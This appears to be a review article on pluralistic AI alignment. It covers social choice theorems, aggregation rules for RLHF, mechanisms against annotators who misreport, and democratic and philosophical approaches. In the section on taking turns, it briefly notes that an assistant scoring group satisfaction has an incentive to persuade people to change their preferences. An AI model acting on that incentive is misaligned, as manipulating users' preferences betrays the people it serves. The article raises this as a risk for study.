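With a sample this large, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population. The number d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility in learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of positions. In the example, d is nine when all combinations are available and one when there are only two candidates.

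The rule's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because the sample may overrate the winner by up to ε and underrate the best candidate by up to ε. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many opinions. The formula doesn't give a number of annotators, because c is an unspecified constant.

Qiu ran no experiments and didn't estimate d for a language model. In neural networks d typically grows at least as fast as the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of them the formula requires far more comparisons than anyone collects. Reward models often work on new prompts anyway, so the bound is probably much too high to guide their training. The theorem also assumes that the developer samples people at random, so a larger sample doesn't help if the annotators all come from one country and the users come from several.

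### Arrow's theorem with a sample

Qiu also asked whether Arrow's theorem still holds when a rule sees only a sample. An unlucky sample can produce any result, so the axioms have to hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows:

- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers x to y, the rule doesn't pick a candidate that ranks y above x when the same candidate with x and y swapped is available.
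- **Independence.** This is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, adapted to samples.
- **Convergence.** Unless the population splits exactly in half over x and y, the rule settles on one order for them as the sample grows.

Non-dictatorship holds automatically, because the rule treats people as interchangeable. Qiu proved that no rule satisfies the three axioms above when the issues have at least three options and all combinations of rankings are allowed.

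The proof turns an ordinary election into a sampling problem. It starts with any election that has an odd number of voters and replaces each voter with an equal share of a population, all holding that voter's ranking. The odd number prevents ties, so a convergent rule gives a definite order for every pair once the sample is large enough. The rule would then solve the original election while satisfying Arrow's axioms, which Arrow proved is not always possible. More data doesn't help, because if the population's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, a larger sample only makes the cycle clearer.

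A second theorem covers the more realistic case in which some combinations aren't available. In Qiu's example, a jury ranks three outcomes (acquittal, community service and prison) for each of three defendants. The first stole $5,000 in a burglary, the second stole $50,000 in a burglary, and the third committed fraud. The jurors refuse to treat the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one. They can therefore always make the first burglar's recommendation more lenient without breaking this rule, but they can't always make it harsher. Qiu calls an order "privileged" if one can always switch to it and leave everything else unchanged.

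For the first burglar, the privileged orders run only from lighter to heavier. The fraud case is unrelated to the others, so every order is privileged, including three that form a circle: acquittal over service, service over prison, and prison over acquittal. The impossibility returns if even one issue has a circle of three or more options. If no issue does, a satisfactory rule exists for at least some sets of candidates, but Qiu left open whether one exists for all sets.

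This adds a way around Arrow's theorem, which is to rely on limits to what the system can produce instead of ruling out certain preferences. Qiu suggests that language models have such limits, for example because they tend to treat similar cases alike. Nobody has shown that these tendencies are strict enough for this approach to work, and a reward model that can rank three answers to a prompt in any order doesn't have such limits.

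### Voting on what a system does

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) assumes that each person's preferences are fully known. Each person has a reward function, which scores every action a system could take in every situation. The goal is a single policy, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, that takes everyone into account.

The obvious method is to add up everyone's points and choose the policy with the highest total, but this requires a common scale for comparing one person's benefit with another's, and economists and philosophers have long doubted that one exists. Suppose policy P is worth 10 points to Ann and none to Ben, and policy Q is worth none to Ann and 6 to Ben. P has the higher total. If Ben's points all double, Q has the higher total, although Ben wants the same things as before and would behave in the same way. Someone who infers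 Ben's rewards from his behaviour can't tell 6 from 12.

Voting rules avoid this problem because they use only the order in which each person ranks the policies. But there are far too many policies to rank. A system that chooses among six actions in each of 243 situations has 6 to the power of 243 possible policies, a number with 190 digits, even without counting policies that act at random.

Alamdari and colleagues scored policies by measuring volume instead of counting. They described each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid region with flat sides. A person's total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a flat cut through the region separates the policies they like less than a given one from those they like more. In place of the policy's rank, Alamdari and colleagues used the share of the region's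 volume on the less-liked side, which equals the chance that the person would prefer this policy to one drawn at random from the region.

With this measure, familiar voting rules work on policies:

- The Borda count adds up each person's share and picks the policy with the highest total.
- Approval voting counts how many people find the policy better than, say, 90% of the region.
- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest share that anyone gets as high as possible.

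Alamdari and colleagues proved that, however much people disagree, there is always a policy that each of them prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the possible policies. For example, suppose an assistant can tell three kinds of joke, and three people each object to a different kind. If it tells each kind equally often, each person prefers this to 44% of the possible mixtures, and no other mixture gives all three people a higher percentage.

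The researchers tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which could be normal, at risk or in the middle of an incident. An inspector could visit one warehouse at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses, and the researchers deliberately gave them rewards on different scales. In the table, each person's result runs from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. The Gini index is 0 when everyone's results are equal. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of everyone's results, so it drops towards 0 if any one person's result is close to 0.

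| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same people | Gini, ten people with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare, same people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

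In the simulation, adding up rewards nearly ignored one person. Even the rule that puts the worst-off person first did badly, probably because a person whose penalties are on a large scale always looks worst off. These results support the argument about scales. But rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them would also remove the effect of arbitrary scales, and the simulation didn't compare voting with that method.

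The volume measure has its own weakness, similar to the problem of clones in elections. What counts as a fair compromise depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Suppose one person wants action X and another wants action Y. The max-quantile rule chooses each half the time. If the engineer lists Y as two identical actions, the region changes shape, and the rule chooses X only 29% of the time.

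Alamdari and colleagues did not test these rules on a language model, and doing so would be hard. Some of the rules are slow in the worst case, though each took less than ten minutes in the simulation. The researchers say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. A chatbot would have far more situations than that, because each possible conversation so far counts as a separate one.

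### Declining to rank

The rules above always produce a decision, but *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes a rule that leaves some options unranked when too many people disagree about them. The paper appeared at both the 2024 pluralism workshop and the 2025 human-feedback workshop.

The user of the method sets a limit on dissent, τ, which must be less than half. The method sorts the options into tiers and compares only options in different tiers. Whenever it ranks one option above another, at most a share τ of people hold the opposite view. It works as follows:

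1. For every two options x and y, count the people who think x is at least as good as y.
2. If they make up more than the share τ, draw an arrow from x to y. The arrow means that too many people would object to ranking y above x.
3. Put two options in the same tier if the arrows lead from each one to the other, directly or through other options.
4. Put the tiers in order by following the remaining arrows.

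Kadekodi and colleagues proved that this method gives as many comparisons as the limit allows. In their example, five people rank four options. With τ at 0, the method ranks A and B above C and D, which all five people accept. If it may overrule one person, it finds a single winner, and if it may overrule two, it ranks all four options.

For the 60 people who rank A, B, C and the 40 who rank B, C, A, the method returns the majority's ranking when τ is 40% or more. When τ is below 40%, it puts all three in one tier, which loses the preference for B over C that everyone shares. It can't keep that preference, because any tiered ranking with B above C overrules at least 40 people, wherever it places A.

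With this method, adding an option can merge tiers but never reverse the order of existing options, as can happen with the Borda count. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the method identifies that option once τ is high enough. When the majority preferences form a cycle, all the options in the cycle stay in one tier, which is a sign of disagreement that equal scores from a Bradley–Terry model would hide.

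On real data, full rankings often overruled many people. Kadekodi and colleagues used votes for basketball players, rankings of seasons of the television show *Survivor*, five published rankings of law schools, five rankings of computer science departments, and 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Without overruling a majority on any pair, they could find a single winner in four of the five datasets and a complete ranking only for sushi. Even the sushi ranking required a τ of 0.48, so it overruled nearly half the people on at least one pair. In the law school data, Stanford and Yale shared the top tier.

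They also trained a small language model, BERT-Mini, to detect toxic chatbot conversations. They used 123 people's judgements of 350 conversations, combining five people's judgements into training labels and checking the model against those of the other 118. Their error measure is the average of two rates, the share of toxic conversations that the model passes and the share of harmless ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

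The selective labels gave an average error of 39.9% on the 118 people, compared with 44.5% for labels from a version of the Borda count. About 60% of those people had an error of 40% or less with the selective labels, compared with about 20% with the Borda labels or a majority vote. Part of the advantage over majority vote may come from having 15 levels of toxicity instead of two. But the Borda labels had far more levels and still did worse, so the number of levels can't fully explain the advantage. An error near 40% is still poor, and the training labels came from only five people.

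The method isn't ready for ordinary RLHF data. It treats a missing judgement as indifference, which keeps its comparisons conservative but also counts as possible dissent from ranking either option above the other. When each annotator judges only a few options, the method tends to put all the options in one tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding assumptions about how people are likely to judge options they haven't seen.

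### Annotators who may be careless or dishonest

All three rules treat people's reports as accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes developers as using a mechanism to obtain feedback from people who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Careless annotators want to save effort and dishonest ones want to change the result, so the two problems need different remedies.

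Developers can't check annotators' answers to questions like which of two poems is nicer, because there is no correct answer. One old idea is to pay annotators when they agree. Suppose two annotators each earn $1 when they choose the same answer, and reading carefully takes effort that each values at 10 cents. If both read carefully and each spots the better answer 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time and each earns 58 cents on average after subtracting the effort. If both always choose the first answer without reading, they agree every time and each earns the full dollar. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) acknowledges that workers who collude on uninformative answers can earn more than honest ones.

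Later mechanisms compare annotators' choices across several tasks. Suppose the developer also deducts $1 when the annotators' choices on two different pairs match. People who always choose the first answer now earn nothing, because their choices always match. Careful readers agree 68% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs, which leaves them 8 cents after the cost of their effort. According to *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), mechanisms of this kind make honest reporting the most profitable equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The result depends heavily on each person using the same strategy on every task.

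Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a poster at the 2025 human-feedback workshop, brought this approach to RLHF. In their model, annotators choose both how much effort to make and whether to report what they think. They defined three properties that a payment scheme should have:

- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** The name points to the problem of annotators who all do well by choosing without reading.
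- **ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility.** In economics, Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility means that honesty is each person's best choice if they expect the others to be honest, given what they believe about them. The symbol ω marks the researchers' own version.
- **Effort Competitiveness.** This concerns whether making an effort pays.

They proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and wrote that they "hope to prove" that it has all three properties. The paper contributes a model, a set of goals and this candidate scheme, but it doesn't prove that the scheme meets the goals or report any test with annotators or a language model.

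Agreement payments also pay people to hide their disagreement when they know they are in the minority, which is a particular problem for pluralism. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% the other, someone in the minority matches a random colleague 40% of the time by being honest and 60% of the time by lying. This problem doesn't arise in Manyika and colleagues' model, which mirrors the assumptions of reward modelling, where dissent is usually treated as error, but it would arise with real people.

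### Paying for influence over a shared model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) dealt with deliberate misreporting in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. They consider a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the total reward, weighted by group size, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

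Suppose a legal department and a marketing department of equal size share a writing assistant that can give cautious or lively replies. The legal department values a cautious reply at 1 and a lively one at 0.5, and the marketing department values them at 0.4 and 1, so the totals are 1.4 for cautious and 1.5 for lively. If the starting model gave both equally often and β, which measures how strongly training follows the rewards, is 10, the trained model gives cautious replies 27% of the time. If the legal department claims to value lively replies at only 0.2, the lively total falls to 1.2 and the trained model gives cautious replies 88% of the time.

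Sun and colleagues proved that a lie of this kind always benefits the group when there is no charge, provided the group values some replies more than others and values even its least favourite above zero. If the least favourite is already at zero, the group can't lower it, but some other lie will very likely work.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from mechanism design. Each group pays for the loss it causes the others. The company charges it the difference between how well the other groups would have done without its participation and how well they do with it. Both figures include the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

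| | Legal department reports honestly | Legal department claims 0.2 for lively replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious replies | 27% | 88% |
| True value to the legal department | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Payment | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Value after payment | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The lie still changes the model, but the group now pays more for it than it gains. Sun and colleagues proved that with this payment, honesty is a group's best choice whatever the others report, and that an honest group never ends up worse off than if it had received nothing and paid nothing. For common types of training penalty, any other payment rule that guarantees honesty differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

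The guarantee of honesty weakens a little when the company measures rewards imperfectly. If its errors are at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying. For seven people and an error of 0.05, that is 0.7 on a scale where the group's value can reach 7. Calculating the payments takes a lot of computing power, because the company has to train an extra model for each group to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main training run, which loses the strict guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative payments.

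They tested the idea on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one task, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humorous ones. In a second task, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the source. To reduce computation, they trained one model for each goal, merged the models in different proportions, and used the rule to choose among the resulting models.

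The test covered two lies a group could tell, overstating its size and exaggerating its differences from the other group. Without the payment, both lies gave the lying group a model that it valued more. With the payment, honesty gave the best result in every case. The payment theorem guarantees this for any fixed set of models, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies would benefit a group with real reward models if there were no payment. The groups were reward models, so the test can't show whether a real department would lie, or how well it could predict the effect of lying.

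The payments require assumptions that Alamdari and colleagues wanted to avoid. Sun's group has to put everyone's rewards on a common scale, for instance by assuming that each group's favourite reply is worth 1, and to treat that value as comparable with money. This is reasonable for departments that share a budget, but it would be hard to defend for a public chatbot, where a poor minority would have to pay for its influence. The payments also work only when the training goal is a sum over groups, which excludes methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off group.

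### Honest reports without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues have since looked for rules that don't need payments, which they consider often impractical. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they showed that existing RLHF algorithms, including pluralistic ones, reward false reports, and that a single strategic annotator can pull the result arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. The team includes an organiser of both human-feedback workshops and one of Manyika's co-authors.

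They also proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm that gives k annotators no reason to lie does k times worse than the best policy. With 40 annotators, it might achieve a fortieth of the possible benefit. Typical losses may be much smaller, but the result rules out a method that always finds the best policy while giving annotators no reason to lie.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found simpler rules by assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of an action, and that the system chooses between two actions at a time. One rule predicts which action each person would want in each case and follows the majority. People gain nothing by exaggerating, because the rule counts only which action they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. For the same reason, a mild majority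 can override a minority with much more at stake, as in the example of the college admissions chatbot.

Another rule is a random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and follows their preferences. Because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, they do best by telling the truth. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can have the same average effect, so nobody has to run the lottery each time the system is used. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% another, the lottery gives the answers in those proportions, which the roadmap by Sorensen's group called distributional pluralism.

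Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated their rules with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies. They don't think strategic reporting is a major problem for chatbots yet, but they expect it to grow as algorithms make more decisions that people openly fight over. An annotator comparing a few hundred chatbot replies has little to gain from lying, but a patient group helping to set kidney allocation rules has a lot to gain.

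## What did philosophy, human-computer interaction and democratic theory contribute?

Every aggregation rule starts from a list of people and their preferences. Somebody must first decide whom to include, what to ask them, and whether the result is binding. At the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop, philosophers, designers of public consultations and researchers in human-computer interaction worked on these decisions. A large group at the 2025 human-feedback workshop doubted that preferences are the right thing to collect.

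### The choices that come before a vote

Kasirzadeh sorts the decisions into two levels. First-order choices define particular values and measure them. Second-order choices settle who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process. She spelled out the parts in an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, and complained that developers often choose among the options somewhat at random, on assumptions they never state. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, a closely related paper, puts the decisions under five headings. They are easy to apply to the Community Alignment dataset:

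| Component | Decision | Community Alignment dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | What counts as a value | Whatever a language model wrote when asked for "diverse values" |
| Origin | Whose values count | 3,603 annotators in five countries |
| Measurement | How to find out what people value | Comparisons between answers |
| Aggregation | How to combine values and resolve conflicts | Left to whoever uses the data |
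| Legitimacy | Who may decide all this, and how | The research team decided |

If each of the five components had only four options, there would be 1,024 ways to build a "pluralistic" system. Comparing the Borda count with majority rule varies only one of those components.

Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism can hide an approach that is still monistic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines monism as the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything. Pluralists hold that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. A company would be value-washing if it advertised that it had collected rankings in 40 countries but fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all of them, because the model would still put every answer on one scale.

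There is some evidence that researchers neglect the first component. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 influential alignment papers and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The reviewers' first list of questions didn't ask whether a paper engaged with human values, because they assumed every paper did.

Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, since insisting on one would contradict pluralism. Her two levels suggest that a company can still be criticized for value-washing, because a process can be more or less legitimate even when no outcome is uniquely right. But somebody has to choose the process, and somebody has to choose that person, and so on. Kasirzadeh proposes a "value card" documenting a system's choices for each component. The card wouldn't end this regress, but outsiders could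 see where the developer stopped asking who should choose.

Another position paper at the workshop, *Model Plurality*, seeks pluralism across models rather than within a single one. It warns that a few similar public models could narrow the concepts people think with and favour some values over others. It calls for technical strategies and economic incentives to produce models that differ in meaningful ways.

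Little of Lazar's philosophy keynote at the workshop is recorded in writing. NeurIPS lists the talk with a short biography and no abstract, and Stone's notice gives only its title and date. Kasirzadeh's paper is therefore the better guide to what philosophy contributed.

### Taking turns

Sometimes no single decision can satisfy a divided group, even when the process is legitimate. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) proposed judging a series of decisions instead. Under what they call temporal pluralism, a system reflects different people's values at different times.

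The method needs a measure of how well things have gone for each person so far, a choice of when to check, and a formula that combines the measurements into one score. In the paper's example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends. It counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, checks the counts after every ten dinners, and multiplies them together.

Suppose three friends want Thai food, two want Italian, and they have 20 dinners together. A majority vote every evening would always pick Thai.

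| Schedule | Product after 10 dinners | Product after 20 dinners | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thai every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai 12 times, then Italian 8 times | 0 | 110,592 | 0 |
| Thai 6 times and Italian 4 times in every ten | 3,456 | 110,592 | about 382 million |

In the last row, the first product is 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 4. No other split of ten dinners gives a higher product, so the formula divides the dinners in the same proportions as the group. A planned schedule also avoids a risk of using a nightly lottery that follows one random friend's wishes. The lottery would give the same proportions on average, but in one of every six stretches of ten dinners, the Italian-lovers would get their way at most twice.

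A schedule's score depends heavily on when the friends check it. If they look only at the final totals, the second schedule is as good as the third, although two people waited through 12 dinners for their first Italian meal. If they check after every dinner, every schedule scores zero, because somebody has nothing after the first evening. Klassen and colleagues recognise that it may be impossible to score well under constant checking, and suggest periodic checks for cases such as a robot that needs time to finish a round of deliveries.

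They also point out that preferences can change, and that an AI system may cause the change. If the assistant persuaded the two people who prefer Italian food to prefer Thai, serving Thai at all ten dinners would raise the score from 3,456 to 100,000. A system that tries to satisfy everyone therefore has an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

This position paper reports no experiment. A system that takes turns has to remember whose preference it followed last time, but a standard reward model only scores one answer to one prompt. Alamdari, Klassen and others had earlier trained systems with an explicit memory for some measures of fairness, but the paper leaves the rest to further work. Turn-taking suits repeated, low-stakes choices best. If 60% of people think a chatbot should never advise hitting a pet and 40% want such advice, the majority wouldn't see giving it in four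 conversations out of ten as a compromise.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) extends the point about time to groups of evaluators, since a scoring guide that is pluralistic for one group may not be for another. The paper leaves open what to do about this.

### How much power the public has

The workshop's contributed talk on democracy levels addressed Kasirzadeh's second-order question of who has the authority to decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which Kasirzadeh co-authored, sets out the full framework. It uses "democratic" to mean that participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision, whereas companies often use the word to mean free access to AI models.

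One framework grades how much power an authority, such as an AI company, has handed over. It takes the idea of a scale from the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. Its running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides on the persuasion rules |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | A public process makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
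| L2 | A public process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The public's rules are binding, as long as they are feasible |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically under set conditions, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Public bodies with checks and balances also decide when and how such processes happen |

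The scale shows how little a voting theorem can matter in practice. At L1, a company can use an ideal rule to combine people's preferences and then ignore the result. The choice of rule starts to constrain the company at L2. From L3 upwards, a badly chosen rule does real damage because nobody can veto its result.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project at about L1. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic merged and edited the principles to train a research model, and later used one clause for a deployed model. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles beforehand. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules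 on individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

Because of that last case, the framework has a second part, which covers the quality of the process. Its criteria include whether participants are representative and informed, whether the process resists manipulation, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a poor process could bind everyone to a poor decision.

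They think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. They use similar reasoning to answer the libertarian objection that people should choose for themselves how they use AI. They accept it for most decisions, but not for those that affect society as a whole, or where what people click on differs from what they would want on reflection. To the objection that public processes would slow development, they reply that these needn't be slow if someone invests in better ones. They offer no figures for this or for their claim that sharing power would cost companies less than regulation, break-up or lost trust, so both are hopes more than findings.

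### Asking the public about goals

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, ran a public process and measured the results. They start from the idea that a person's preference between two answers reflects both what the person wants and what they predict. Suppose Alice compares replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive and picks the reply she thinks will help most, but she has no medical training and may be wrong. Someone who picks the other reply may want the same outcome. In that case the two disagree only about facts, but a reward model would record a disagreement over values.

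They therefore asked the public for goals and left the means to experts, using chatbot conversations about mental health as the test case. The process had several steps:

1. About 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should achieve or avoid and submitted more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each, and a model predicted the missing votes.
2. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft objectives.
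3. Seven mental health experts improved the wording.
4. About 300 more people voted on the objectives. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least favourable group.
5. Experts wrote rules for the chatbot and judged how far each rule would help with each objective.

In the test for broad support, a statement's score is its level of support in the group that likes it least. If 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, it scores 40. A statement that 65% and 60% agree with scores 60, although its average support is slightly lower. The researchers also ranked the final objectives with a Borda-style score, so the public process still ended in aggregation rules.

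One resulting objective was for the user to avoid impulsive actions, and a matching rule was that the chatbot should not give unsolicited advice, such as telling someone to break up with their partner. GPT-4o rates how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 to 1. The reply's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on rules that the experts thought more helpful. For example, a reply that fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and fully breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

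Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every group by age, religion, party and other divisions. An earlier process, in which the public voted on a policy for chatbot behaviour, reached 76% support. On 65 replies, the automatic score had a correlation of 0.84 with mental health experts' judgements of whether a reply served the objectives. In 96% of comparisons, a reply that the experts judged to serve the objectives scored higher than one they judged to work against them.

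The level of support is less informative than it seems, because few people would vote against helping users avoid impulsive actions and the first step had already selected statements on which different groups agreed. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions produced the gain over 76%, but the breadth of the goals could explain it equally well. The participants were also much keener on AI than the country as a whole, with 19% more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in a national survey. The match with experts is based on few replies, and if some of the experts who wrote the rules also judged the replies, it partly measures their agreement with themselves.

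A side result weakly supports the main idea. The researchers asked experts whether they personally supported each rule before asking what the rule would achieve. Personal support correlated slightly negatively with how useful the rule proved for scoring replies (−0.17 on average), while ratings of the rule's effects correlated positively (0.23).

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for what people share and left conflicting wishes to later work. Their method in effect reduces the area of conflict before anyone has to vote. People who disagree about goals, as they do over whether a chatbot should refuse certain requests, would still need a rule for settling their disagreement.

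### Simulated deliberation

Researchers in human-computer interaction asked how ordinary developers could use these ideas. The NeurIPS site lists Bernstein's keynote without its own title or an abstract, but he and Gordon had earlier worked on "jury learning". In that system, a developer who wants to classify toxic comments, for example, chooses the members of a panel of simulated annotators. The developer can also give extra weight to dissenting voices, so the choice of whose views count is explicit.

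Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues built on this work in *Plurals* (2024), a free Python library, and presented an early version at the workshop. Jury learning counts votes, but *Plurals* has simulated people talk to one another first. The idea comes from theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that citizens should exchange reasons before they decide.

A developer sets up agents, a structure and, optionally, a moderator that sums up their contributions. The agents are language models playing particular people. The library can draw a real respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and turn that person's demographics and political views into instructions for the model. The structure determines which agents see each other's contributions. Agents can work separately, in a chain, in a two-sided debate, or in any network without loops. For example, a company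 revising an email about a workplace incident could have an agent playing a woman comment first, then pass those comments to agents playing a personnel manager, a press officer and a new employee. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this "interactional pluralism" and consider it distinct from the roadmap's three kinds because it concerns how agents exchange views as well as which views they hold.

Researchers tested whether simulated focus groups could write text that appeals to real people. In each experiment, 20 people recruited online made repeated blind choices between a text from the simulated group and one the same model had written without the group.

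| Text | Who chose | Simulated group | Share who preferred its text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch for a solar panel company | Conservatives | Ten conservatives said what they would want, and a moderator wrote the pitch | 88% |
| Description of a charter school | Liberal parents | Three liberal parents criticised a draft, and another agent revised it | 69% |
| Proposal for a homeless shelter nearby | Liberals | Three liberals criticised a draft, and another agent revised it | 66% |

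A plausible explanation for the solar result is that the model produced political clichés, such as a founder who was a veteran, when simply asked for something conservatives would like, while the simulated conservatives mostly asked for ordinary practical features. The other two results are harder to interpret, because the focus-group text went through a round of criticism and the comparison text didn't. Three critics with no political identity might have improved the text just as much.

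The experiments also measured appeal, which isn't the same as representation. A politician could use the system to find wording that gets an unpopular plan past a neighbourhood, a risk Ashkinaze and colleagues discuss. They say the software shouldn't replace human deliberation, which also benefits the people who take part. They also accept that nobody knows in general when a model imitates a person accurately. This uncertainty matters more if training weakens models' ability to express opposing views, as the experiments on cultural disagreements found.

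### Are preferences too thin?

All of these projects except Kasirzadeh's largely take people's stated or simulated wishes as given, but *Full-Stack Alignment*, a poster by Lowe, Edelman and colleagues at the 2025 human-feedback workshop, did not. They argued that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm if the operator's institution has bad goals. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for the market. They called for aligning AI systems and institutions together, and blamed part of the failure on how both represent what people value.

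The longer version by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) makes three complaints about preferences:

- Preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and an addict's scrolling looks like enjoyment.
- Preferences leave out reasons. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits because speech can harm people's dignity. They could argue about this, but a ranking records only that they differ, as if it were a matter of taste.
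- Preferences treat social life as private benefit. People applaud because applause is how an audience shows appreciation, and a personal reward for clapping is a poor description of that.

Edelman and colleagues also criticize written principles, the usual alternative. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. People also tend to write political slogans when they propose principles. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values are right, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not which opinions they express.

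Their main example is a method that Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in *What are human values* (2024) and tested on a representative sample of 500 Americans. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some began with an answer like "don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another. These judgements form a network, the "moral graph", from which an algorithm picks the winning values. Afterwards, 89% agreed that the process and outcome were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

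An earlier draft by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force had listed social choice theory, game theory and welfare economics among the inadequate tools of the twentieth century. The poster's abstract criticises the same family of models without naming social choice. Heitzig and Holliday co-wrote the poster, so the criticism came partly from within social choice theory.

### What a social choice theorist could reply

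A theorist could answer that the complaint is about the ballots, which voting theory has never required to record selfish or unreflective wishes. A person can rank options by conscience after a week of discussion, and Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings just as it does to tastes in food. Conitzer's group had already suggested collecting written comments and treating principles as voters. The theory of judgement aggregation addresses reasons by studying how groups combine connected beliefs, as with the answer that had to be both safe and helpful.

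Better input from participants doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule in the moral graph. Judgements about which value is wiser can form a Condorcet cycle, just as preferences can, and choosing how the algorithm breaks the cycle means choosing an aggregation rule. Edelman and colleagues list the formal properties of democratic value aggregation as an open question, which social choice theorists know how to study.

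*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related point from the pluralist side. It starts from the premise that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A system must still pick one course of action, so it has to rely on hidden weights, arbitrary tie-breaking, or a human decision every time. A theorist would add that a voting rule is at least a tie-breaker people can inspect and debate in advance.

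The theorist also objects that somebody has to decide which wishes count as real values. In the abortion example, a language model interviews a participant who sincerely thinks that the Bible settles the matter, and it turns this view into a concern for mentors and conscience. That may be a deeper description of what the person values, or it may be a more secular one. Edelman and colleagues answer that preference methods aren't neutral either, because researchers must choose which comparisons to ask about. That is true, but a plain ballot at least keeps the participant's original answer.

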